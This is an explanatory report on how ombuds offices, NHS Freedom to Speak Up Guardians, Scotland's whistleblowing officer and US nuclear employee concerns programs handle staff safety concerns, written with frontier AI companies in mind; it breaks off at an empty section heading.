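# Ombudspersons, Speak-Up Guardians and Other Intermediaries for Employee Safety Concerns, and What They Offer AI Companies

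## Kinds of office that receive staff concerns, and the choice between neutral and advocate

Many organisations, and some governments, have an intermediary, an office or person that receives employees' safety concerns and helps carry them to someone with the power to act. Examples include those in English hospitals, US nuclear plants, US federal agencies and several European states. The best-known kind is the ombuds, from the Swedish *ombudsman*, a representative. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have to decide whether they want an intermediary and, if so, what kind.

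Some intermediaries only listen and advise, some investigate, and some argue the employee's case. Practitioners have disagreed for decades about whether the person who hears a concern should also advocate for whoever raised it.

### Why staff keep quiet

Hospital nurses can already take concerns to their managers, so an intermediary adds something only where staff hold concerns back or nobody acts on them. *Fear and Futility* (2023), a report by the National Guardian's Office, which then led speak-up work across the English National Health Service (NHS), named fear and futility as two barriers. It drew on four questions from the yearly NHS Staff Survey. Two measure fear of detriment, the British term for any harm done to a worker for raising a concern, from exclusion to dismissal; US sources call it retaliation. The other two measure futility, the belief that nothing will happen as a result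 of raising a concern.

In the 2022 survey, 71.9% of respondents said they would feel secure raising a concern about unsafe clinical practice, but only 56.7% were confident that their organisation would address it. The figures were similar in the 2025 survey, which 729,423 staff answered, at 71.1% and 55.49% according to the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026). So at least 15 in every 100 respondents would feel secure raising a concern but are not confident that their organisation would address it. The survey measures attitudes, and people may act differently when a real case comes up. The respondents not counted as feeling secure include everyone who answered "neither agree nor disagree".

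The survey did not ask about doubt, which is another cause of silence. Pappas (2021), in *The Paradox of Informal Justice*, a study of university ombuds, drew on earlier research to list reasons people hesitate to complain, including fear of not seeming credible, of losing relationships and of retaliation. Rowe and MacAllister (2025), in *The Unique—and Effective—Quartet of Standards of Practice of Organizational Ombuds*, add that people often do not know where to go or how to begin. A nurse who sees only her own ward may not know whether two thinly staffed night shifts were bad luck or the hospital's normal practice.

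Each cause needs a different remedy. Confidentiality helps with fear, and an experienced listener helps with doubt. Neither does much about the sense that speaking up is futile, which fades only when somebody gets an answer from management.

### Five roles and one nurse

Suppose a nurse works nights on a ward where one registered nurse often has to care for two nurses' patients. She has told her ward manager, who agreed but changed nothing. She might be able to turn to five kinds of intermediary: a rights coordinator, an investigating authority, a board-level champion, an advocate or a neutral organizational ombuds.

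A rights coordinator has the narrowest job, which is to inform. The coordinator would tell the nurse which laws protect her, which bodies she may report to, and where to complain if the hospital punishes her. The coordinator would not judge whether the staffing is unsafe, contact the hospital for her or represent her.

An investigating authority establishes facts. It would take her formal report, ask for rosters and incident logs, interview her managers and reach a finding. It owes her only a fair inquiry, so it may conclude that the staffing was acceptable. Its questions may also reveal who complained, since few people know the night rota of one ward.

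The board-level champion is a director who is accountable for whether the whole system for raising concerns works. Others would handle the nurse's own case, and she would probably never meet the champion. A good champion would notice that reports from her ward went unanswered, ask the executives why, and check that nobody had punished the staff who made them.

The American Bar Association defines an advocate ombuds as one who evaluates claims objectively but has the power or the duty to advocate for those "found to be aggrieved". The advocate would therefore test the nurse's account before backing it. If the account held up, the advocate would push the chief nurse for more staff, go to meetings with the nurse who complained, and object if the hospital moved her to another ward for complaining. The advocate could not order an extra nurse onto the shift, and the ward manager could hardly treat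 the advocate as his own confidant.

An organisational ombuds is a neutral, informal and confidential adviser inside the organisation who makes no findings. The ombuds would listen to the nurse, help her separate what she has seen from what she suspects, and go through her options, such as a talk with the chief nurse, a detailed anonymous letter or a formal incident report. With her permission, the ombuds could approach a senior manager. If other nurses had raised similar concerns, the ombuds could report a pattern without naming anyone. But the ombuds would not investigate the rosters, rule on whether she is right or take part in her grievance hearing. Talking to the ombuds also does not count as notifying the hospital, so the visit would leave her no record to prove that she gave a warning if a patient later comes to harm or the hospital retaliates against her.

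In practice, these kinds of office overlap. Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, whom English health organisations appoint to support staff who raise concerns, also count impartiality among their values, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Titles can also mislead. Rowe, Hedeen and Schneider point out in *What Do Organizational Ombuds Do?* (2020) that some corporations give the title "ombudsman" to compliance officers or customer complaints staff. An employee who confides in a compliance officer with that title may have made a formal report without meaning to.

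### The four principles of the organizational ombuds

The International Ombuds Association, the main professional body for organizational ombuds, bases the role on independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. It overhauled its standards in 2022 and has since drafted clarifications, asking members for final comments by 16 July 2026. *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (International Ombuds Association, 2026) shows the existing clauses beside the proposed ones, which keep all four principles intact.

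To stay independent, an ombuds works outside the ordinary chain of command and reports to the highest authority possible. The ombuds chooses the program's staff, runs its budget and decides alone whether and how to take up a concern. An ombuds may not report to a department or hold a second post that could compromise the work, and may not make policy or impose discipline outside the ombuds program.

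The principle of impartiality requires an ombuds to have no stake in how a matter ends, to promote fair processes without advocating for any person or outcome, and to decline cases that bring a conflict of interest. The International Ombuds Association used to call this principle "neutrality". Its *IOA Standards of Practice/Ethical Principles FAQs* (2020) explain that a task force proposed the change because many practitioners thought the old term implied passivity. Rowe and MacAllister hold that an ombuds is neutral only about people and particular solutions, not about law or ethical behaviour. On their account, an ombuds who spots a troubling pattern may suggest that managers collect data and consult staff, but should not write the definitive draft of the new policy, because the ombuds would then own it.

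Under the principle of informality, an ombuds office makes no business decisions, does not rule on disputes, conducts no formal investigations and takes no part in disciplinary or grievance procedures. It keeps no permanent records containing confidential information, and employers may not require anyone to visit it. It also does not accept notice on the organisation's behalf. An organisation is on notice when it legally counts as having been told of a problem, and it may then have to act. Rowe and MacAllister trace this feature to the law of agency, under which a court may treat a report to someone with the authority to respond to a complaint as a report to the employer. An ombuds without that authority can hear the same report without triggering any duty.

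Confidentiality covers the visitor's identity and everything that could reveal it. Under the existing standards, an ombuds may disclose when silence could result in "imminent risk of serious harm", when both the visitor and the ombuds think disclosure is wise, or when the ombuds must answer a formal complaint of professional misconduct. The ombuds must resist disclosure outside the organisation unless a court or regulator finds that stronger interests require it. The proposed text replaces that exception with one for disclosure that the law expressly requires. How far US courts will honour the promise of confidentiality is disputed.

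These rules depend on one another. An ombuds who kept case files would constantly be asked for them, and confidentiality would weaken. An ombuds who could discipline managers would hold authority from the organisation, so telling the ombuds would count as giving the organisation notice. Rowe and MacAllister conclude that the ombuds model will probably collapse if an employer adopts only some of the standards. Their reasoning is persuasive on notice and records, but they are defending the profession in its own journal, and they do not compare offices that kept all four rules with offices that dropped one.

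### The dispute over neutrality

An ombuds cannot order anyone to do anything, so a problem gets fixed only if a manager chooses to fix it. The case for neutrality is that managers speak more openly to someone who has not come to accuse them, so a neutral ombuds will get further with them than an advocate would. This argument depends mostly on the claim about managers, which Rowe and MacAllister support from experience. They report that senior people often use ombuds offices more than their numbers would suggest. Critics can accept this and still object that access to managers matters only if the ombuds uses it. The employer can withdraw that access, which gives the ombuds a reason to avoid the questions managers would like least. A body with legal powers to demand documents does not need the employer's goodwill to get them.

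Neutrality also lets the accuser, the accused colleague and a manager who shares the worry all trust and use the same office. This matters for the nurse, whose ward manager agreed with her. *Fear and Futility* describes leaders in the health service who themselves struggle to be heard when they try to address problems such as understaffing. An office that served only one side would lose such people. However, people may trust a neutral office even when it does little for the weaker party. Pappas cites a survey of students who had taken complaints to an ombuds. About half the cases ended unfavourably for the student, yet most of those students still thought the process fair and felt renewed trust in the organisation. Supporters of ombuds can read this as proof that people value a respectful hearing. Reynolds, a critic whom Pappas quotes, argues that an informal office can supply a "heady dose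 of apparently procedural justice" while the actual injustice remains. The survey fits both readings, but Reynolds's should worry an employer more when the concern is about safety, because the ward may still be understaffed even if the nurse is satisfied with how she was heard.

Talking to an ombuds starts no formal procedure, which suits someone who is unsure whether she has a case. Pappas cites research in which a majority of people would not have come forward without the ombuds's confidentiality. But this informality also protects the employer. If a nurse talks only to the ombuds, the hospital can truthfully claim that nobody notified it. Pappas, again citing Reynolds, warns that an employer can abuse the office to talk people out of their claims. Defenders answer that the ombuds may direct visitors to where a formal complaint counts as notice to the employer. That answer holds only if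 the ombuds explains clearly, at the start of the first conversation, that talking to the ombuds does not count as notice.

The case for an advocate rests on unequal power. A hospital controls a nurse's rota, references and pay, knows its own procedures and has lawyers. Supporters of advocate offices argue that treating the two alike leaves this imbalance in place, so the office should side with the weaker party. The usual reply is that a neutral ombuds already reduces the imbalance by explaining the rules and helping the visitor choose a course of action. Another reply is that complaints can be wrong, and the colleague they name may have no more power than the person complaining. The United States Ombudsman Association, in *USOA Participation on ABA Ombudsman Committee*, called advocate offices "antithetical" to the impartial examination of complaints. That objection is strongest against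 an office that issues findings, since readers will discount a finding from a declared partisan. It is weaker against an advocate who issues none and leaves others to establish the facts.

The other argument for advocacy is that a neutral may leave a danger unresolved. Suppose the nurse describes the understaffed night shifts and then asks the ombuds to do nothing, because she is afraid. Months of understaffing raise the odds of a fatal mistake without making one imminent on any given night. The exception for imminent harm may therefore never apply, and even where it does, it allows the ombuds to disclose the danger but does not require it.

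Defenders of the neutral model can point out that existing standards let an ombuds raise a concern on their own initiative, as long as the visitor's identity is protected. Wagner's *The Organizational Ombudsman* goes further, holding that an ombuds must take steps to keep a problem from recurring. Blair's *Reimagining the Role of the Organizational Ombuds* (2017) argues for an openly activist reading of the job. The International Ombuds Association's *Draft Compendium Document* (2026), a guide to the proposed standards, describes the ombuds as "not a passive employee" and lists intervention by the ombuds as one of three paths after a visit, alongside action by the visitor and a formal complaint.

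Two weaknesses remain. First, on a ward with one registered nurse at night, any mention of the problem points to her, so protecting her identity can prevent the step that would help patients. Second, Wagner's obligation is hard to reconcile with a standard that gives the ombuds sole discretion over whether to act. The January 2026 guide includes a note marking this "tension between visitor autonomy and ombuds discretion" for a larger review.

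In practice, the distinction between neutral and advocate is less clear than either side's theory suggests. Pappas examined how university ombuds in the United States handled sexual misconduct complaints between 2011 and 2014 and found that many did advocate, some for individuals, some for a particular outcome and some for the institution. He argues that discretion makes this unavoidable, because an ombuds who decides which concerns to pursue must first decide what is unfair, and then works to correct it. The federal government had just tightened enforcement and universities feared liability, so the frequency of advocacy may differ in hospitals or companies. His explanation still applies there, because every organizational ombuds has the same discretion. An employee should therefore ask what an office tends to advocate for under pressure, and who pays its staff.

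The choice depends largely on what discourages staff from raising concerns. A neutral, confidential office helps those who fear exposure or doubt their own judgment. But when staff raise concerns and nothing happens, as the English survey suggests is common, an office that can only suggest options to managers does not address their main complaint. Safety concerns also affect people who never visit the office. An ombuds can be fair to a nurse and her manager while nobody speaks for the patients, who bear the risk.

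### Why one office should not advise, investigate and support the same person

Giving a single office all the jobs means a nurse has only one place to go, but the roles of adviser and investigator conflict. A good adviser wants to hear the weak points of her story, including the shift when she made a mistake herself. If the same office later investigates, it must either use what she said in confidence or ignore evidence it knows about. A nurse who foresees this will tell the adviser less.

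Combining these roles in one office also weakens the investigation. The office may have told the nurse what to report and how to word it, so it would be judging its own advice. Her manager would be interviewed by an investigator who had spent weeks helping her, and could reasonably dispute the findings. The nurse needs support most if the finding goes against her or if colleagues turn on her afterwards, and her supporter would then have to challenge the office's own report.

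An office with the power to investigate can hardly promise that a first conversation is off the record, because a court is likely to see it as a place where the organisation receives complaints. A concern raised there may then count as legal notice to the organisation.

The usual remedy is to separate advice from investigation. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority, a national body, keeps them in different departments. To do the same, a company needs different people for each job, confidential files, and a rule that nothing passes from adviser to investigator without the employee's consent. A small employer may not have enough people for this. The nurse must also tell her story more than once, and she may decide to stop at any handover.

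## Speak-Up Guardians in the English health service

England introduced Speak-Up Guardians in response to a hospital scandal. In the late 2000s, patients at Stafford Hospital suffered prolonged neglect under Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust. (A trust is a public body that runs one or more hospitals or other health services.) Sir Robert Francis, the barrister who chaired the public inquiry, found that staff had tried to raise the alarm and that the hospital had ignored or punished them. Other trusts had the same problem, so the government commissioned a wider review from him, *Freedom to Speak Up*, published in 2015. *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness*, an interview study of the reforms that followed, reports that both inquiries identified fear and a sense of futility as barriers to speaking up.

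Francis proposed that every trust appoint a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian and that a national guardian lead them. The National Guardian's Office opened in 2016. Official guidance that year described the guardian as an independent and impartial adviser whom staff could consult at any stage, with access to everyone in the organisation up to the chief executive and, if necessary, to people outside it. Like advocates, guardians support the person who comes to them and press managers for an answer, but they cannot order anyone to act.

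### One concern, from the ward to the board

Take again the nurse whose ward manager agreed that the night shifts were too thinly staffed and then changed nothing.

Speak-Up Guardians usually work for the same hospital trust as the staff who bring them concerns. The NHS Standard Contract, which sets the terms on which the health service buys care, requires trusts to have a guardian, and that duty continues in 2026/27, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain part of NHS Standard Contract* (2025). The trust decides nearly everything else, including who the guardian is and how many hours it pays for, although some organisations buy the service from a commercial supplier. Current guidance from NHS England, the national body that oversees the health service, is set out in *Freedom to Speak Up development and support*. It says that trusts should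 recruit through a standard framework and that new guardians must complete six online training modules before taking on a case.

A nurse with a safety concern first has to find the guardian. Since 1 July 2026 each organisation has had to publish its guardian's contact details, so that staff on leave and former staff can also get in touch. In a big trust she may first meet a "champion", a colleague who explains the service and points people to the guardian. Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust has 16 champions for more than 17,000 staff. In the National Guardian's Office's final annual report, *Annual Report April 2025* (2026), the trust's guardians wrote, in their own assessment of the service, that doctors now speak up more often and that the champion for estates staff had brought out previously unseen concerns among porters.

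A nurse who raises a concern with a guardian has probably also raised it with the hospital. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, the UK's whistleblowing law, a concern raised through a procedure the employer has authorised counts as raised with the employer. So, unlike a visit to an organizational ombuds, the conversation is not off the record, and she can later point to it as a warning she gave the hospital.

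Next the guardian logs the case under one or more national categories: patient safety or quality, worker safety or wellbeing, bullying and harassment, inappropriate attitudes and behaviours, and detriment. The nurse's case would belong under at least the first two. Until the returns for March 2026, guardians typed these figures into a database run by the National Guardian's Office. Employers now submit them, without names, to NHS England every quarter, so responsibility for the figures has moved from the guardian to the organisation they describe.

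The guardian then takes the concern to somebody who can change the rota, perhaps the chief nurse. If the chief nurse does nothing, the guardian can go to the executive director who leads on speaking up, then to the non-executive director with the same brief, and then to the chair or the senior independent director. A guardian's influence at each stage depends on access and persistence, because a director can listen and still leave the rota unchanged.

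The design is weakest when the concern is about the board itself. Suppose the directors had approved the thin night staffing to save money. The guardian's salary, hours and local escalation routes would then all depend on those same directors. The guardian would have to take the concern outside the organisation, either to NHS England, which has a policy for handling concerns from other organisations, or to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects and rates health providers. The nurse could also approach either body herself. Until the end of June 2026 she could also have gone to the National Guardian's Office, which was a "prescribed person", a body to which workers can report with legal protection.

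Some guardians run into trouble with their own employers. The National Guardian's Office took 184 support calls from guardians in the year to March 2026. About 37% came from guardians who wanted help in the role, often because leaders gave them little backing or too few protected hours, and 6.4% involved concerns about detriment. These are small numbers for a network of about 1,500 people, but guardians who had given up on national help would not have called, so the calls cannot show how common the problem is.

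Finally, the guardian should make sure the nurse hears what happened and ask whether she would speak up again. Between April and September 2025, 74.1% of the 5,304 people who gave feedback said they would. The National Guardian's Office took this as a sign of sustained confidence, which seems too generous. There were 18,113 cases in the same period, so fewer than three in ten produced feedback, and the people who replied may differ from those who did not. People may also say yes even if nothing changed, like the students who trusted their ombuds after losing.

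At South Central Ambulance Service, a member of staff had told others parts of what happened in a sexual assault but gave the full account only to the guardian, Simon Holbrook, because they trusted him to be independent and to keep it confidential. The disclosure exposed gaps in the service's procedures and inconsistent handling of similar cases, and Holbrook fed the lessons into national work on sexual safety. The person later chose to leave the organisation. Holbrook tells the story himself, so it is evidence of what a good guardian can do, not of what usually happens.

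### What the National Guardian's Office could and could not do

The national office had only the equivalent of 16 full-time staff, all CQC employees, and a budget of roughly £1.6 million a year from the CQC and NHS England. Its funders had cut that budget by 5% in 2023, according to NHS England's *National Guardian's Office update and priorities for 2024/25*.

Most of its effort went into training and supporting guardians. In 2025/26 it trained 456 new guardians, and 1,070 existing ones completed its mandatory yearly refresher course. It arranged 271 conversations between new guardians and experienced mentors and answered 4,196 enquiries. It wrote national guidance, sometimes with NHS England, and kept a public register of guardians. It also ran sessions for the boards of five trusts that had low staff-survey scores for speaking up or had asked for help. Every quarter it published figures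 on the cases guardians had handled.

The office's strongest tool was the Speak Up Review, an inquiry into an organisation or a group of workers where speaking up seemed to be failing. The last one, from March 2026, covered temporary staff. About 60% of temporary workers said they felt they had no voice in the health service, and many feared losing future shifts if they spoke up. The office made six recommendations, and the CQC responded by adding temporary workers' access to speaking-up processes to its draft inspection frameworks. An earlier review found that insecure visas and unfamiliar systems discouraged overseas-trained staff from speaking up, and it led to changes in recruitment guidance for employers.

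All of this relied on persuasion. The government had set up the office without its own statute, and the office was not a regulator. It could not make a trust hand over documents, produce a witness or carry out a recommendation. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body is also a small national organisation, but its investigators can by law seize materials, compel staff to give evidence and enter premises, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025).

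The office also did not settle individual disputes. It could advise the night nurse and her guardian and use cases like hers to spot a pattern worth reviewing, but it could not rule on whether her ward was safe or whether the trust had treated her fairly. If the trust dismissed her, the office could not reinstate her or award her compensation, and she would have to bring a claim in an employment tribunal.

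### The record in numbers

The network began in 2017 with about 200 guardians, all in NHS trusts. It had more than 1,200 by 2023/24, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2023/24*, and 1,519 in 820 organisations by March 2026. Only 417 of those worked in NHS trusts. Another 385 worked for independent providers, 285 in primary care (such as family doctors' practices) and 162 in hospices. These figures are for people, not hours, so a full-time guardian and a manager who does the job alongside other work each count as one. Turnover is high. The office removed 304 guardians from the register during 2025/26 because they had left the role or had not kept up their training.

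Cases grew in most years:

| Year | Cases | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 | +73% |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | +32% |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 | +26% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 0% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | +24% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | +28% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | +19% |
| April to September 2025 | 18,113 | 0% on the same months of 2024 |

The growth stopped in 2025. Guardians handled 18,163 cases between April and September 2024 and 18,113 in the same months a year later. The office introduced a new records system in April 2025, which may have changed what guardians counted, and the news in July that the office would close may also have played a part. Six months of figures are too few to separate these explanations. The final report has no data for the second half of the year because the office had to finish it before those returns arrived. The number of cases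 is also a weak measure of safety by itself, since it can rise because staff trust guardians more or because more is going wrong.

Between April and September 2025, 41.6% of cases raised with guardians involved inappropriate attitudes and behaviours, 39.2% involved worker safety or wellbeing, and 17.7% involved bullying and harassment. Patient safety or quality featured in 17.0%, or 3,083 cases, down from 18.7% in 2023/24. Francis proposed guardians after patients had suffered, yet five in six cases have no recorded link to patient safety. The categories probably understate the link, because a surgeon who humiliates junior staff also discourages them from pointing out mistakes. Even so, an office opened to catch safety problems is likely to spend most of its time on how colleagues treat one another.

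People raised 12.2% of cases anonymously. In the rest, they identified themselves, at least to the guardian, which is a good sign for the role's confidentiality. The figure excludes staff who were too frightened to make contact.

Roughly as many people tell guardians that someone has punished them for speaking up as in 2022/23, but these reports of detriment now make up a smaller share of a larger caseload. They made up 3.9% of cases in 2022/23, according to a press release on the newswire Pressat, or about 1,000 cases. In the first half of 2025/26 they made up 2.6%, or 475 cases, which would be about 950 in a full year. Some detriment also happens after a guardian closes a case, when a promotion or a reference goes wrong, and the guardian may never hear about it.

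### One title, many jobs

The most thorough research on the role is *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'* (Jones, Maben and colleagues, 2022). The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder, paid for the study. The researchers first reviewed the international literature on getting health staff to speak up, then interviewed 87 guardians at acute hospital and mental health trusts by telephone. Finally, they spent three months in six trusts, four acute and two mental health, observing guardians at work and interviewing them, their colleagues and staff who had raised concerns. They also spoke to national figures.

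Jones and colleagues found that the guardian role varied widely between trusts. The national guidance on introducing guardians was broad, and trusts decided the rest for themselves. Some guardians worked full time with resources, while others had little time and no resources and combined the work with another role. Jones and colleagues call "Freedom to Speak Up Guardian" an umbrella term and conclude that comparing guardians' effectiveness means little unless the comparison accounts for these differences. National averages have the same weakness, because they combine well-supported guardians with those who have little time for the role.

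Time was the most damaging shortage. Many guardians told the researchers they had too little of it to respond to concerns properly, analyse what they were hearing or develop the role. Analysis can be neglected without much notice, because guardians still have to see the people who come to them. If several nurses on different wards report understaffed night shifts, the most useful thing a guardian can do is notice that they are describing the same problem, but a guardian with half a day a week may never compare the cases.

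Guardians adapted the official guidance on counting concerns, so two trusts with the same caseload could report different totals. According to NIHR Evidence's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardians need more support, study finds*, the national office discouraged guardians from recording the ethnicity of people who spoke up, though some guardians thought this data could strengthen the voice of minority staff. In a small team, a record of someone's ethnicity may be enough to identify them, but without any such data, a trust cannot tell whether some groups never come forward.

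Jones and colleagues list five conditions for introducing the role well: an early strategy that people in the trust develop together, supportive policies, regular monitoring, enough time and resources, and an organisational climate that fits the values of speaking up. The list is sensible, but the last condition is close to the result that guardians are supposed to bring about. A guardian will be more useful in a trust whose leaders already welcome concerns, even though such a trust has less need of one.

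The researchers acknowledge that the people who agreed to talk may have favoured guardians or given answers that sounded good. One researcher also sat on an advisory group for the National Guardian's Office. The project began in 2018 and the final report went to reviewers in early 2021, so it describes the role's first years. The researchers recommended another look at least five years after the role's introduction. The study explains how trusts introduced guardians but did not measure whether patients became safer. Its findings on resources are the most secure because they match the office's later support calls.

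### Why the government closed the national office

In 2024 the Health Secretary asked Dr Penny Dash to examine six organisations involved in patient safety, including the National Guardian's Office. She published her findings on 7 July 2025 as the Department of Health and Social Care's review of the patient safety landscape. Her general criticism was that the system was cluttered. Around 40 organisations had a formal role in the quality of care, and one public inquiry had counted more than 1,400 recommendations from 30 earlier inquiries over 30 years. Dash thought too many functions sat outside the hospitals and other providers that had to deliver the improvements.

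She argued that the National Guardian's Office duplicated work that providers now did themselves, since guardians were in place and NHS England also supported them. She also thought the office was distant from the people it was meant to support and influence because the CQC housed it. She recommended keeping local guardians but making providers responsible for them, with the CQC checking that they did the job. In her view, this would raise the profile of staff concerns and allow a quicker response.

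The government accepted all nine of Dash's recommendations on the same day, in a statement published as the UK Parliament's *Report on patient safety across the Health and Care landscape in England* (2025). The government's reason was that staff and patient voice "should not be kept at arm's length".

The national office's distance from hospitals is a stronger argument for closing it than duplication is. An office with 16 staff could do little about a rota in a particular hospital, and a board that takes responsibility for its own guardian has fewer excuses. Dash also noted that the share of staff confident that their organisation would address a concern had hardly moved, from 56% in 2015 to 56.8% in 2023. But hospitals could not do much of the office's work themselves. No trust can publish comparable figures for every other trust or credibly review its own treatment of temporary staff. Closing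 the office also saved only about £1.6 million a year, out of the £60 million or more that Dash attributed to newer safety bodies. And guardians are kept at arm's length from management because managers may be the subject of a concern.

The announcement also caused confusion about local guardians. The government's 10 Year Health Plan, as quoted by the whistleblowing charity Protect, described "the distinct role of the guardian" as no longer required. The phrase referred to the national guardian, and in August 2025 NHS England and the health department confirmed that local guardians would stay in the standard contract.

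NHS England then consulted on the transfer in January and February 2026 and set out the result on 16 April in NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*. The National Guardian's Office closed on 30 June. Its work went in several directions:

| Function | National Guardian's Office | Since 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of guardians | One public national register | Each employer lists its own guardians online |
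| First training for guardians | Ran the course and kept the records | NHS England hosts the course; employers make sure guardians take it |
| Refresher training | Compulsory every year | Optional, if NHS England decides to host it |
| Confidential advice to guardians | Its own staff | A team at NHS England |
| Psychological support for guardians | A national programme through the CQC | Employers, once the national programme ends on 31 December 2026 |
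| Case data | All guardians reported | NHS England collects from trusts and local commissioning boards only |
| Speak Up Reviews | About one a year | None; NHS England shares themes from data and networks |
| Checks on trusts' arrangements | Supplied data for CQC inspections | The CQC checks during its inspections of trust leadership |

Some of these changes are administrative. NHS England's consultation paper, *Future of Freedom to Speak Up*, reports that most of the roughly 4,000 yearly enquiries concerned training, guardians' contact details and data returns. A contact centre can handle those. NHS England's pause in national data collection for primary care and independent providers during 2026/27 matters more. Trusts and commissioning boards had 495 of the 1,519 guardians in March 2026, so organisations with about two thirds of all guardians now report no data nationally. Trusts probably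 handle most cases, which limits the loss, but the role was least established in the newer and smaller services.

The end of the reviews is harder to assess. Respondents to the consultation supported national learning from speaking up, but many felt that the reviews had not yet had their intended effect. That criticism is fair, because the office that conducted the reviews could only make recommendations. NHS England's replacement will draw on advice sessions with guardians, discussions in their networks, data and its own casework. NHS England will have more information and authority than the old office, but it will also be reporting on a system that it helps to run.

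### The warning of a chilling effect

Five days after NHS England published its plan, the trade magazine Health Service Journal reported experts' warning that the takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to speak up (*NHSE whistleblowing takeover 'will have chilling effect'*). Similar worries had surfaced from the start. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary who had set up many of the organisations under review, agreed with Dash that the system needed simplifying, but in *Patient Safety Watch Newsletter* he named the abolition of the national guardian as one of two concerns about the proposals.

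The charity Patient Safety Learning (2026) gave the fullest version of the argument. It thinks that staff with a sensitive concern may be less willing to contact NHS England than a separate body. It doubts that NHS England can credibly analyse the staff survey, because it would seem to be assessing its own performance. It also expects the gap between good and bad employers to widen. Giving leaders more responsibility may work well where they care about speaking up, but elsewhere the CQC's infrequent inspections become the main way to find the problem. As a precedent, the charity points to trusts that have not published their plans for responding to safety incidents, although national guidance requires them to.

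Some people in the consultation welcomed the move of guardian support to NHS England because it carries more authority with trusts. Others feared that guardians would hesitate to confide in a regulator. NHS England says the staff who advise guardians will be suitably separate from those who handle the whistleblowing disclosures it receives as a prescribed body.

Both sides may be right about different people. The night nurse probably never dealt with the national office and will notice little if her guardian stays in post with the same hours. A guardian at a hostile trust, where the board itself is the problem, has more to lose. That guardian could once ring an office that dealt only with speaking up. The alternative now is a team inside the organisation that oversees the trust's performance, and guardians may wonder who else will hear what they say. Few guardians are likely to be in this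 position in any one year.

It is too early to know whether the warning was right. The first full quarter under the new arrangements ended on 30 September 2026, so its figures are unlikely to be out yet. Only administrative material has appeared since July, and some of it is late. In April NHS England promised that guidance on submitting data would be ready by July, but its later page for trusts and guardians, which describes the closure as already past, still listed the guidance as coming soon. NHS England also plans to review the guardian networks and its expectations of primary care during 2026/27. It was still discussing with the CQC how inspectors would assess compliance, so the check meant to replace the national office was unfinished when the office closed.

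The government is merging NHS England into the Department of Health and Social Care, which adds to the uncertainty. Patient Safety Learning points out that nobody has explained what will happen to NHS England's speaking-up work after the merger. National responsibility for guardians may move for a second time within a few years.

### Scotland's whistleblowing officer

Scotland's health service, which the Scottish Government runs separately, chose a different design. Since April 2021 the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman, who also handles people's complaints about public services, has served as the Independent National Whistleblowing Officer for the NHS in Scotland.

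A nurse there would first raise her concern within her own health board, as she would with her employer in England, and a confidential contact can advise her. National standards give the board five working days to answer a simple concern and 20 to investigate a complicated one, although it can extend the 20 days. If she is not satisfied with the answer, she can take the case to the officer, who can examine how the board handled her concern and how it treated her for raising it. The officer has the legal power to demand documents and evidence.

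In Scotland, an outsider can examine a board's conduct in an individual nurse's case and publish a conclusion. Neither the English guardians nor the National Guardian's Office ever had this power. The difference is clearest when the board is at fault. An English guardian can then pass the concern to NHS England or the CQC, but those bodies have many other duties and need not give the nurse a ruling on how her trust treated her.

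The officer can make recommendations but cannot force a board to follow them, though a report to the Scottish Parliament can make refusal embarrassing. A nurse who wants compensation for dismissal still has to go to an employment tribunal. The officer also usually gets involved only after the board has finished its own procedure, so a ward could run short of nurses for weeks before anyone independent looked at the case. Jones and colleagues recommended research in Scotland and Wales to compare their approaches with England's. That research would need to cover the first conversation about a concern, where guardians are strongest, as well as the final review, where the Scottish officer is.

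## Employee concerns programs at US nuclear sites

Employee concerns programs at US nuclear sites receive safety concerns outside the normal management line, investigate them and report back to the worker. In contrast, an English guardian passes a concern to someone else to investigate, and Scotland's whistleblowing officer usually waits until the health board has finished its own investigation. The most detailed evidence about the US programs comes from sites where they failed, because regulators then examined them closely.

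### How a program handles a concern

The Hanford site in Washington State made material for nuclear weapons during the Second World War and the Cold War. Contractors now clean it up for the US Department of Energy, and they all follow the department's *Hanford Site-Wide Employee Concerns Program Procedure* (2024).

Suppose a Hanford technician believes that a colleague signed off a pressure test that nobody ran. The procedure encourages him to tell his supervisor first, since that is usually quickest. If the supervisor brushes him off, or he would rather not tell the supervisor, he can go to his employer's concerns program or the one run by the Energy Department's Hanford office. Both have a 24-hour hotline. The program's manager must have direct access to the organisation's chief executive and be independent of the line managers who run the work.

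Staff first sort concerns by how serious the danger is. If a concern involves an immediate threat of death or serious injury, they must tell the responsible manager or the safety office immediately, and the response must begin within 24 hours. They have three working days to evaluate a serious hazard and 20 for a lesser one. For concerns unrelated to health or safety, the goal is 90 working days.

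At intake, a staff member writes down the concern, asks what the technician has already tried and what outcome he wants, and, where possible, has him confirm that the written version is accurate. The staff member also has to explain the limits of confidentiality. The program will share his name only with people who need to know it, but a duty to act on a danger can override his request for secrecy. He can stay anonymous, but staff may then close the concern if they have too little to investigate.

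The program can then keep the case, refer it to another organisation or transfer it. If the program refers the technician's concern, perhaps to an engineering group, that group must report its findings back and the program must check that they are adequate. If the program transfers the concern, it closes its case and its staff don't have to follow what happens next. Program staff normally keep concerns about safety or retaliation, while discrimination claims under equal employment law and disputes covered by a union contract go elsewhere.

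If the program keeps the case, it may try an informal fix or mediation before it investigates. An investigator reads the test records, interviews witnesses, inspects the equipment and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The technician's immediate supervisor cannot investigate unless the technician agrees. At the end, the program has to tell the technician the result, review any new information he offers and, if he is still unhappy, direct him to other places he can take the concern.

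Unlike a visitor to an organizational ombuds, the technician gets a record and an answer, but he should treat even the first conversation as a report to his employer. The same office also receives and investigates concerns, so a worker who wants private advice about a half-formed suspicion may need to look elsewhere.

### Who has to have one

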